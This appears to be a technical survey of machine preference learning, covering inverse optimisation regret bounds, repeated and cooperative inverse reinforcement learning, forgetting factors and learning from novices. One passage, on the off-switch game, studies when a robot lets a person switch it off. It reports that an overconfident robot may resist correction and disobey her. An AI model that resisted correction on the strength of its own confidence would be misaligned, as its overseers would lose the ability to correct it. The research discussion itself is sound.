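If a doctor treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is 10% or higher and sends the others home, her treatment threshold $c$ is 0.1. This implies that she considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If every diagnosis were certain, doctors with very different values of $c$ would make identical decisions, and the learner could not tell them apart.

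Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in $c$ and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. Halving the error only doubles the number of decisions needed. If close cases are rare, however, the learner may wait a long time for them. The method assumes that the correct decision is always better than the wrong one, which rules out a doctor who wants to miss heart attacks. This is another weak normative assumption, and few people would dispute it.

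The doctor might not use all the available information. Suppose two patients each have a 12% probability of a heart attack based on their symptoms alone, and a blood test changes this to 4% for one and 30% for the other. The doctor ignores the test and treats both. She sends home a third patient, whose probability is 8% based on symptoms but 25% with the test. If we assume she uses the test, she treats a patient at 4% and sends one home at 25%, which no threshold can explain. If we know she ignores it, we can infer that her threshold lies between 8% and 12%. Laidlaw and Russell show that, given enough decisions, we can recover $c$ exactly if we know what kind of restricted rule the doctor uses. Under a further condition, we can do so even if we must also infer which restriction applies.

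Both the learner and the doctor need the true probabilities for the estimate of $c$ to be correct. If the doctor believes that patients with a 5% risk have a 10% risk, she will treat them, and the learner will set $c$ to 0.05 instead of 0.1. It will then infer that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when she considers it only nine times as bad.

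## Learning preferences while decisions are being made

A hospital resident who works alongside an experienced doctor has to propose treatments long before she knows how the doctor weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects and cost. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, use this example to introduce online inverse linear optimisation. The doctor's preferences stay the same throughout, so the difficulty is only that the resident must act before she has learned them. Each patient is one round:

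1. A situation arrives with a set of options $X_t$. Each option $x$ is a list of $d$ attributes, such as a treatment's effectiveness and its cost.
2. The learner recommends the option $\hat x_t$ that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$.
3. The observed agent chooses the option $x_t$ that scores highest under the true weights $w^*$.
4. The learner compares the two options and updates its weights.

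The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^* \cdot (x_t - \hat x_t).$$

Each term measures how much worse the recommendation was than the agent's own choice, by the agent's standards. The learner never observes these terms, because it sees what the agent chose but not how much better that option was. It can also have low regret without finding the right weights. If all the available treatments cost the same, the resident can be completely wrong about how much the doctor cares about cost without adding any regret.

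### Learning from each disagreement

Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider first treated the problem this way in 2017. In the full version of that work, Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, describe several updates, including a simple one based on gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,(x_t - \hat x_t).$$

The learner compares the agent's choice with its own recommendation. It raises the weight of each attribute on which the agent's choice was better and lowers the weight of each on which that choice was worse. The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the new weights fall outside the permitted range, the learner moves them to the nearest permitted point.

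Suppose a travel assistant rates trains from 0 to 1 for speed and cheapness. A passenger gives these attributes weights of 0.8 and 0.6, but the assistant starts with 0.6 and 0.8. The fast train has ratings of (0.9, 0.3) and the slow train (0.4, 0.8). By the assistant's weights the fast train scores 0.78 and the slow one 0.88, so it recommends the slow one. By the passenger's own weights they score 0.90 and 0.80, so she takes the fast one, and the regret for the round is 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the assistant's new weights are

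$$(0.6,\ 0.8) + 0.3 \times (0.5,\ -0.5) = (0.75,\ 0.65).$$

The fast train now scores 0.87 and the slow one 0.82, so the assistant would recommend the fast one next time.

The update works because the learner must have scored its own recommendation at least as high as the agent's choice. If $r_t$ is the regret in round $t$, it follows that

$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\alpha\, r_t + \alpha^2 \|x_t - \hat x_t\|^2.$$

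A large mistake therefore brings the weights much closer to the true ones, and since a distance cannot fall below zero, the learner cannot keep making large mistakes. If the first weights are within a distance of 1 of the true ones and no two options are more than 2 apart, summing the inequality over all rounds gives $R_T \le 1/(2\alpha) + 2\alpha T$. Choosing $\alpha$ to minimize this bound gives $2\sqrt{T}$. The bound is then 20 over 100 rounds, or 0.2 per round, and 200 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round.

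### From a growing total to a fixed one

A total of $2\sqrt{T}$ still grows without limit. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) explain that a learner might do better because seeing the best option is more informative than the feedback in most online learning problems. Omar Besbes, Yuri Fonseca and Ilan Lobel had already reduced the regret to the order of $d^4 \ln T$, and Sreenivas Gollapudi and colleagues to $d \ln T$. Their methods track the region where the true weights could lie and use a point at its centre. Sakaue and colleagues achieved $d \ln T$ with much less computation using an online Newton step. This method records the directions in which the learner has already corrected its weights and takes shorter steps in those directions than in unexplored ones.

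In autumn 2026, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast method whose total regret is proportional to $d$, regardless of the number of rounds. In the same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced this to the order of $\sqrt d$. Sakaue's method is hardly practical because it recommends options partly at random, has no proven polynomial limit on its running time, and guarantees only that regret is at most $2^{21}\sqrt d$, or about two million times $\sqrt d$.

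A month later, Gupta and colleagues lowered the guarantee to less than $13\sqrt d$ with a deterministic, polynomial-time method. The method of Cai and colleagues permanently shortens its steps in directions it has explored, so it can shorten them only a little each time. Gupta and colleagues shorten them more, but cancel the shortening once the weights have moved far enough in that direction.

Apart from the constant, nobody can improve on $\sqrt d$. Suppose each of $d$ attributes has a true weight of either $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, with equal probability, and each of the first $d$ rounds tests a different attribute by offering one option with a rating of 1 on it and another with a rating of $-1$. Nothing in earlier rounds helps, so the learner is wrong half the time and loses $2/\sqrt d$ whenever it is. Its expected total loss is $\sqrt d$. (Sakaue and colleagues state this lower bound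 as proportional to $d$, because the options in their version grow larger as $d$ increases.)

With 100 attributes, every learner has an expected regret of at least 10 in the worst case, while Gupta and colleagues guarantee that their learner's regret stays below 130 however many rounds there are. Simple gradient descent has a guarantee of $2\sqrt T$, which is lower than 130 for up to about 4,000 rounds, so it offers the better guarantee for an assistant that expects to book a few hundred trips.

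Mistakes can continue forever even when the total loss is finite, since losses of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to about 1.64. Akira Kitaoka's *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the number of mistakes is finite when every attribute is a whole number within fixed limits and the best option is always unique. Taihei Oki and Shinsaku Sakaue's *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) had earlier proved that regret is finite for sets of options with a special exchange structure.

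### Observed agents who make mistakes

Most of these results assume that the agent always chooses the best option. If its choices had nothing to do with its preferences, the learner could learn nothing from them, so no method could limit the learner's losses compared with the best options. Sakaue and colleagues therefore keep the formula for $R_T$ but let $x_t$ be whatever the agent chose. The simple $2\sqrt T$ argument also holds under this definition, since it requires only that the learner's recommendation be best by the learner's own weights.

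Let $D_T$ be the total value the agent has lost through its own mistakes. For this case, Sakaue and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $d\ln T + \sqrt{D_T\, d \ln T}$. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) improves this to order $\sqrt d + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T}$, and the learner does not need $D_T$ as an input.

Suppose a careless passenger loses an average of 0.1 per trip. Over ten times as many trips, $D_T$ is ten times as large, but its square root is only about 3.2 times as large, so the assistant's average loss compared with her choices approaches zero. It may still lose an average of 0.1 per trip compared with the best trains, because it has only learned to choose about as well as she does. A Bayesian learner with an accurate model of her mistakes could choose better than she does. The regret bounds don't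 require such a model, but they also don't guarantee any improvement on her choices.

| Work | Order of the regret | Assumption about the observed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | $\sqrt T$ | Chooses the best option, in the main results |
| Sakaue and colleagues | $d\ln T$ | Chooses the best option; mistakes add $\sqrt{D_T\, d\ln T}$ |
| Cai and colleagues | $d$ | Chooses at least as well as the learner recommends |
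| Sakaue, September 2026 | $\sqrt d$, on average | Chooses exactly the best option |
| Gupta and colleagues | $\sqrt d$ | Chooses at least as well as the learner recommends |
| Sakaue, November 2026 | $\sqrt d + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T}$ | May make any mistakes; the regret compares the learner with the agent's actual choices |

Sakaue's November paper also covers a learner that, in each round, guesses what something is worth to a person and is told only whether the guess was too high or too low. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, the expected total error is of the order of $\sqrt d/(1-2p)^2$, regardless of the number of rounds. Raising $p$ from 10% to 30% makes this quantity four times as large.

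### Corrections only after mistakes

In all these methods the agent reveals its choice in every round. For longer tasks this would mean giving a demonstration each time, which would soon become tiring. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that receives a demonstration only after it makes a mistake. The person has a reward function that applies in every task, such as a driver's standards of courtesy. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. A car with only the parking reward might park neatly but block in other cars.

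For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If this policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best by the person's standards, she accepts it without comment. Otherwise she demonstrates the optimal policy.

A learner can find out a lot from each demonstration if it chooses the tasks. It can let the person either stay in a state or move to a reference state with a reward of zero, and vary the task reward for staying. If she starts leaving when the task reward falls below −0.3, her own reward for that state is 0.3. Each demonstration can test every state at once and halve the range of possible rewards, so seven are enough to find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Amin and Singh's earlier method needed about 20 for a similar precision because it also had to find the best and worst states.

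Usually the tasks arrive in an order the learner can't control. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the learner maintain an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of reward functions, that contains all the candidates. The learner plans for the reward function at the centre. A correction shows that the person's policy is better than the learner's under her true reward function, although the learner's policy seemed at least as good under the central one. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a smaller ellipsoid around the other half. With ten unknown rewards, each correction reduces the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4%.

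With $d$ unknown rewards, the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, however many tasks arrive. This is a weak guarantee for the person giving the demonstrations, because with ten unknown rewards and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the proven bound is well over 1,000 mistakes. The proof also assumes that her demonstrations are optimal, since a single bad one can make the learner permanently discard her true reward function.

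The person must also notice when a policy is bad. Amin and colleagues say that if she doesn't notice, the policy arguably should not count as a mistake. That seems fair for a slightly crooked parking job, but less so for a savings plan whose faults appear only after twenty years.

### The cost of planning again

Repeated IRL is closely related to online inverse optimisation, because a policy can serve as an option. The policy's attributes are the average discounted numbers of visits to each state, and its score is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the state's reward. To recommend the best option, the learner must solve a planning problem, and solve it again whenever its weights change. The gradient and Newton updates need only one such solution per round, whereas maximum entropy IRL needs one for every adjustment of its weights.

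The update itself can also be slow. A method that tracks the possible region adds a constraint for each observation, and Sakaue and colleagues estimate that a round of Gollapudi's method takes time proportional to at least the cube of the number of rounds. After ten times as many rounds, each new round could take a thousand times as long. The online Newton step instead stores a $d \times d$ table, which stays the same size however long the learner runs.

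Planning takes less computation when it starts from the previous solution. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves all the values in repeated sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a guess of zero can be wrong by up to 10, and it takes 66 sweeps to bring every error below 0.01. If the last update changed no reward by more than 0.01, no value changed by more than $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, so a learner that starts from the old values needs only about 22 sweeps.

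In 2019, Saurabh Arora, Prashant Doshi and Bikramjit Banerjee developed an incremental form of maximum entropy IRL for demonstrations that arrive in batches. With each new batch, the learner starts from its previous weights, and it stores an average of the observed features instead of the old demonstrations. If 20 earlier walks averaged 0.4 visits to a tea shop and 5 new ones average 0.8, the new average is $(20 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 0.8)/25 = 0.48$.

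The method also handles occlusion, where the learner can't see part of the behaviour, such as when a patrolling robot passes behind a wall. The learner uses its current reward function to estimate what the robot probably did there, adds this to the average, infers a new reward function, and repeats. A wrong reward function can persist for some time because the learner fills the gaps with behaviour that fits it.

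### Options the learner never offers

A learner can also create gaps in its data by limiting what it offers. The regret bounds assume that the agent chooses from everything available, whatever the learner recommends. Suppose a third train runs along the coast. The passenger values it at 1.0, the fast train at 0.9 and the slow one at 0.8, but the assistant's estimates are 0.6, 0.87 and 0.82. If it shows her only the two trains it rates highest, she takes the fast one every time, as it predicted, so it never updates its weights. Over 100 trips she loses a total of 10 compared with taking the coastal train, but the regret measured against her observed choices is zero.

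If the assistant had shown all three trains, it would have discovered its error on the first trip, even while recommending the fast one. This is why a learner in online inverse optimisation can always recommend what currently looks best and still have low regret. The problem is harder for a learner that sees only a noisy score for the option it picked, and Sakaue and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for that case.

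Varied situations can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves regret of order $d \log T$ for a learner that always acts on its current estimate, if situations arrive at random. It contrasts this with an earlier analysis in which an adversary chose the situations and a similar learner could keep losing at a constant rate. However, random situations do not help if the assistant hides the coast train every time.

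Some exploration is then necessary, and the passenger bears any loss from it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the coast train is worth 1.0 to her and an 80% chance that it is worth 0.5. Booking it to find out would give her 0.3 less value on average than the fast train. The expected gain on each later trip is only 0.02, so she would have to make 15 more trips to make up the loss. If the assistant serves many people with similar tastes, the experiment may be worthwhile overall, but a passenger who travels only once bears the expected loss and gets none of the later gains.

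A user usually loses less when the assistant offers an option than when it imposes one. The assistant could show the coast train in place of the slow one and let her choose. If she would have preferred the slow train on one trip in twenty, by a margin of 0.2, she loses an average of 0.01 per trip. But this works only if she already knows how much she likes the coast train. If she would have to ride it to find out, she may never choose it, and the assistant will learn nothing from showing it.

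### Acting in order to teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her can reduce the need for such experiments. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan formalised this idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a robot try to maximise the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_\theta(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R)\right].$$

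Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action, $a_t^R$ is the robot's, and $\theta$ describes the person's preferences, which only she knows. The robot has a prior over $\theta$ and learns from what she does, so she may choose an action because it is informative, even if another would be slightly better for her at that moment.

Suppose tea is worth 1 to a woman, and a robot considers it equally likely that coffee is worth 1.2 or 0.5 to her. A tea shop is one step away and a coffee shop three, so with a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the coffee is worth either 0.97 or 0.41. If she acts only for herself, she goes for tea in both cases and the robot learns nothing. From the next day on, the robot will bring her a drink from a machine that has both, and it will choose tea because the average value of coffee is only 0.85.

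If coffee is worth 1.2 to her, she does better by walking to the coffee shop. She loses about 0.03 today, but the robot will then bring coffee, and she gains 0.2 every day afterwards. In the other case she goes for tea, and that choice is now informative too, because the robot knows that she would have gone for coffee if she preferred it.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell says modelling this kind of communication can make learning much faster. The gain depends on both sides understanding the lesson the same way. A robot that took the woman's walk as a purely selfish choice would conclude that coffee is worth at least 1.23 to her. It might then fetch coffee from the distant shop when she would have preferred tea from the near one. The game also assumes that she knows her own preferences and can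 plan a lesson, and it involves only one person and one robot.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues used the same framework to study when a robot should let a person switch it off. Suppose a robot believes that its plan is worth 1 to her with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of $2p - 1$. If it lets her decide, and she makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, the expected value is

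$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q.$$

The robot should therefore let her decide if $q$ is less than $1-p$, meaning that she is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan. A person who never errs meets this condition as long as the robot has any doubt. Hadfield-Menell calls the assumption of a rational person "very, very strong", and with real people, whether the robot should defer depends on how much it has learned. At $p = 0.6$, it should accept her decision even if she is wrong 30% of the time, but at $p = 0.95$, only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

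A robot that learns online may thus accept correction at first and later have reason to resist it. This is harmless when its confidence is justified, but Hadfield-Menell reports that a robot whose model includes too few of the things a person cares about becomes overconfident and disobeys her more often than it should. For instance, a robot that considers only which drink she prefers may keep bringing her coffee when she is trying to sleep better and has told it to stop.

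## Changing environments and changing preferences

Suppose a woman who has always gone to the coffee shop starts going to the tea shop. Coffee is worth 1.1 to her, tea is worth 1, and her discount factor is 0.9. Three different changes could explain the switch:

- The environment changed. Both shops used to be one step away, and the coffee shop has moved to three steps away. After discounting, its coffee is now worth only 0.89 to her when she sets out.
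- Her knowledge changed. The coffee shop was always three steps away, and she has only just noticed the tea shop.
- Her preferences changed. Both shops are still one step away, and tea has come to be worth 1.2 to her.

An assistant with a machine that makes both drinks should bring her tea only if her preferences changed. It could find out by offering her both, because she would take the coffee if she still preferred it. If she takes the coffee, the assistant could look at the timing and at other people to learn why she switched. If a shop moved, the change would affect every customer from the same day, and moving the shop back would reverse it. If she just discovered the tea shop, only she would be affected, but telling another customer about it might make that customer switch too, even though nothing in the street has changed.

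A learner that only watches has to wait for such situations to arise. It can infer the agent's knowledge too, as Evans and colleagues do when they infer beliefs, biases and utilities together, but then many combinations of these can explain a single switch to tea.

The distinction also depends on how the learner describes the outcomes. Suppose the woman finds out that coffee has been keeping her awake, and now takes tea even when both drinks are in front of her. If the outcomes are "coffee" and "tea", her preferences have changed. If they are "coffee and a bad night" and "tea and a good night", her preferences are the same and she has learned what her choice leads to. Asking her may help, because someone who has learned something will often call her earlier choices mistakes, while someone whose taste has changed will say that coffee was right for her at the time.

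### How quickly to forget

A learner that doesn't know why behaviour changed can still limit the damage by giving old observations less weight. With plain counting, a learner that has seen 100 choices of $A$ needs to see 100 choices of $B$ before its estimate reaches even odds. Alternatively, it can multiply its old counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ before it adds each new choice:

$$n_A \leftarrow \lambda\, n_A + x_A,$$

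where $x_A$ is 1 if the person chose $A$ and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.95$, no count can exceed $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so 100 choices of $A$ leave a count of 19.9. After $k$ choices of $B$, the counts are

$$n_A = 19.9 \times 0.95^k, \qquad n_B = 20\,(1 - 0.95^k).$$

These are equal when $k$ is about 13.5, so the learner needs 14 choices of $B$. After 1,000 choices of $A$, a learner using plain counting would need 1,000 choices of $B$, but the learner that forgets would still need only 14.

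The price is a permanently noisy estimate. Suppose the person's preferences are stable and she chooses $A$ 70% of the time. The standard error of the learner's estimate settles at

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}} = \sqrt{0.21 \times \frac{0.05}{1.95}} \approx 0.07.$$

The estimate is as accurate as a plain average of 39 choices, however many choices the learner sees. It keeps fluctuating, mostly between 55% and 85%, while the standard error from plain counting falls to 0.014 after 1,000 choices. A forgetting factor of 0.99 reduces the permanent error to about 0.03, but the learner then needs 49 choices of $B$ to reach even odds.

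The best factor depends on how fast the preference changes. If the chance of choosing $A$ drifts at random around these levels, 0.95 is about right for a typical change of 2.4 percentage points between choices, and 0.99 for a change of half a point. The speed is seldom known in advance, but the learner can test which factor would have best predicted the person's past choices.

Forgetting works less well when an old situation comes back. If roadworks block the way to the coffee shop for a month, the learner forgets most of what it knew about the woman's taste for coffee and has to learn it again afterwards. It would do better to remember both situations and work out which one applies.

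This can also be much faster. Suppose the learner knows that a person always has one favourite, picks it 90% of the time, and has a 1% chance of changing favourites before each choice. After a long run of $A$, two choices of $B$ raise the probability that her favourite has changed to about 50%, and a third raises it to about 90%. The learner needs so little evidence because it already knows what kind of change to expect.

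### A lake where the goal moves

Sajid and colleagues ran a test on their frozen lake that shows the same advantage. The Frisbee lay on one of two squares and the hole on the other, and reaching the Frisbee scored 100 points. In one version they stayed where they were for all 500 episodes. In the other, the researchers swapped them at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. They ran each version 200 times and reported these average scores:

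| Agent | Frisbee stays in place | Frisbee and hole swap |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Q-learning with constant exploration | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning with declining exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent's model contained only two contexts, one for each arrangement of the Frisbee and the hole. After a single fall into the hole, the agent could therefore infer that the Frisbee was on the other square, and it recovered after one episode. An agent that guessed in the first episode and then failed only once after each of the five swaps would average 98.9, which matches the reported score.

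The reinforcement learning agents had to unlearn the old reward location and learn the new one. After the first swap, their scores stayed low for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian agent kept counts of where it had found the reward. These counts kept growing, so it took longer to recover after each swap. Q-learning with constant exploration adapted faster. With its learning rate of 0.5, each update kept only half of the old estimate, which is equivalent to a forgetting factor of 0.5.

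The researchers had given the active inference agent its preference for the Frisbee, so the test measures how well an agent tracks a goal's location, not whether active inference can track a changing preference. The comparison also favoured the agent that knew about the two contexts. Sajid and colleagues grant that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs about contexts might do as well, and they leave the comparison with richer methods open. Knowing the contexts would be less useful if the Frisbee moved to a third square, which neither context allows for.

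### Preferences formed in an unstable world

A later study, *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), did let preferences form while the environment changed. In its method, called Pepper, the agent first learns a model of its environment. The researchers then freeze the model, and the agent learns only preferences, by adding to Dirichlet counts at the end of each episode. No outcome carries a reward.

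The researchers tested Pepper on a lake of 16 by 16 squares for 50 episodes of 50 steps each. They called the lake 0% volatile if its map never changed, and 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% volatile if the map changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps. They measured exploration by calculating how far apart the agent's paths were in different episodes.

When the agents learned preferences over the states in their own model, exploration followed an inverted U as volatility increased. On the unchanging lake, they kept to a small patch and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. At 50% volatility, they explored most and took long paths away from their starting points. At 100%, their habits were settled again. A typical agent headed for one of two places, depending on where it started, however the map changed. Sajid and colleagues interpret this as the agents ignoring changes too random to learn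 from.

The rise in exploration is harder to interpret than the fall. Episodes always began at the same place on the unchanging lake but at varying places on the volatile lakes, which would by itself make the paths differ. Agents that couldn't learn preferences also explored more when the map changed. The return to settled behaviour at 100% is better evidence that the learned preferences mattered, because the starting places varied there too.

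Agents that learned preferences over a few kinds of reward outcome showed no such clear pattern. Most squares in the lake were neutral, so these agents mainly learned to prefer neutral ones.

Pepper gave a stranger result in a three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. The researchers changed the tiles repeatedly, and the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute the preference to fast counting, a small number of possible views and a model that predicted those views well. The walls were also the only part of the room that never changed, which probably contributed to the preference.

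The researchers also tested agents that forget, keeping only the preferences from the last five episodes. These agents learned and unlearned preferences even on the unchanging lake, and the relation between volatility and exploration changed from an inverted U to a slight, roughly linear one. Five agents are too few to establish the details, but the result fits the trade-off in the counting example, where a learner that forgets remains uncertain in a stable world.

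Sajid and colleagues warn that without a reward function, designers lose the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They consider Pepper unsuitable for systems that need this control, such as autonomous vehicles, unless someone first establishes precise preferences under supervision. The grey walls are an example of the problem, since the agents adapted to a changing room by settling on something nobody would have asked them to do.

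### Watching a novice

The standard softmax model treats an observed agent's mistakes as random slips whose probability stays the same. A novice, however, makes mistakes because she doesn't yet know what her actions lead to, and those mistakes depend on what she happens to have seen. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a novice can still reveal more about her preferences than someone who already knows the environment.

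Their example resembles a vending machine with two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the machine gives the wrong fruit. Suppose a person knows these probabilities, values her favourite fruit at 1 and the other at −1, and chooses by softmax with $\eta = 2$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, she presses the button for her favourite 96% of the time, so an observer can learn a great deal about her taste from one press. If $\epsilon$ is 0.4, the choice of button matters much less and she presses the right one only 69% of the time. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, both buttons are equally good and an observer learns nothing about her taste from her choice.

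A novice presses her first button at random. Suppose she gets a banana and, with no other information, estimates the button's value as the value she places on a banana. She then repeats the press 88% of the time if she likes bananas and 12% of the time if she doesn't. An observer who sees the banana and then the repeated press can therefore be 88% confident that she likes bananas. This inference works for any value of $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, she is wrong to credit the button, but the observer can still infer her preference from that mistake.

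Giles and Chan also showed that observing an agent while it learns can distinguish reward functions that lead to the same settled behaviour. They built an environment with four reward functions that differed only by potentials. A settled softmax agent would behave identically under all four, so observing one left each reward function with a probability of 25%. A novice starts with the same estimates whatever its reward function, but the potentials affect how those estimates change. After enough demonstrations from a novice with $\eta = 5$, the probability of the true reward function approached 100%.

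However, the observer needs to know whether it is watching a novice. On a 5 by 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, that probability had barely risen if the observer mistook a novice for a settled agent, or the reverse. Mistakes about how the novice learned were usually less harmful. For one kind of novice, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the learning rules it might have assumed.

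The observer's error was greatest in the early demonstrations and shrank as the novice's behavior stabilized. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people try a task before researchers record their demonstrations. Practice makes the usual model of choice more accurate, but leaving it unrecorded loses the period in which a novice might reveal the most.

### Using improvement as evidence

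An observer can assume only that a novice gets better, without modelling exactly how she learns. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) made this assumption in *Learning from a Learner* and looked for a reward function under which the observed agent's policy improves over time. Each change in policy then serves as a comparison, with the later behaviour preferred to the earlier. They tested their method on agents that used various reinforcement learning algorithms. An observer that optimised the recovered reward could outperform the agent it had watched.

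The assumption that a person's later choices are better is doubtful over short periods, because exploring often makes things worse for a while. If someone goes to her usual bakery on Monday, then tries a new one on Tuesday and dislikes it, her later choice was no better than her earlier one. The assumption is more reasonable over months.

Other methods assume a particular rule for how the agent improves. Suppose a list of numbers $\theta$ defines its policy, and it changes them by gradient ascent:

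$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \nabla J(\theta_t),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the same weighted sum of the gradients for each feature. An observer that can see how $\theta$ changes can therefore solve for the weights. It must know $\alpha$ to find their scale, since doubling every reward and halving $\alpha$ would produce the same changes.

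In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the policy's parameters after each update, as well as samples of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only states and actions, but it assumes that the agent follows this update rule with a small, known learning rate. These assumptions can hold when one program observes another, but nobody knows a person's learning rate, or even whether people learn this way.

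### What a novice's choices can prove

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked how much an observer can infer from weaker assumptions. They first assumed only that the observed agent has vanishing average regret, meaning that its average loss per step, compared with the best fixed way of behaving, approaches zero over time.

This is enough to learn what the agent likes best. When there is only one state, the observer can assume that the agent's last action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the agent's regret. With several states, the observer remembers the last action in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

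An observer may never learn how an agent ranks the options it doesn't choose. Suppose someone orders coffee every day. She would have no regret whether coffee were the only drink she liked or she liked every drink equally, so the observer would not know what to bring her if the café ran out of coffee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish such cases in general, which means the error in the estimated rewards may never shrink.

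They then assumed that the agent chooses by softmax and that its estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. In this case the observer can use the share $p(a)$ of times that the agent has chosen each action:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln p(a) - \text{average of } \ln p \text{ over all actions}\right).$$

If someone has chosen coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and juice 10%, and $\eta$ is 1, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Subtracting the average sets the zero point, which is otherwise arbitrary. Early choices made in ignorance distort these shares, but their influence fades as the record grows. If the agent's total error over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error approaches zero.

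The observer can start only after the agent has tried every action, and the guarantee is weak for actions that the agent rarely takes. The observer also has to know $\eta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a real person might never estimate her rewards perfectly, and then their assumption of convergence fails.

This method counts every choice equally, which is sensible if the person is learning about stable rewards. If her preferences were changing, the observer would want to forget the early choices.

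### Helping someone who is still learning

In many applications the learner also has to act on behalf of the novice. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a person who faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In each round she asks for an arm, and a robot decides which one to pull. She sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests.

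If a person already knows which arm is best and requests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has requested most, and its expected total regret stays finite. If she is still learning which arm is best, the same robot can settle on a worse one. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and nothing otherwise. If the better arm gives nothing the first time, she goes back to the safe one. The robot concludes from her repeated requests that the safe arm is best, and neither of them tries the other arm again.

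A robot that accounts for her learning can avoid this by pulling every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pulling the one she requests most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret then approaches zero if she most often requests the arm with the best record so far.

They also simulated people who learned in different ways, using 50 rounds and four arms that each gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much a trained robot changed the total reward, compared with leaving the person alone.

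| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the arm with the best record, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might still prove good, with softmax noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
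| Follows a nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot wrongly assumed that the person knew the best arm, its help was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The robot with the right model also slightly hurt the nearly optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the robot's imperfect training.

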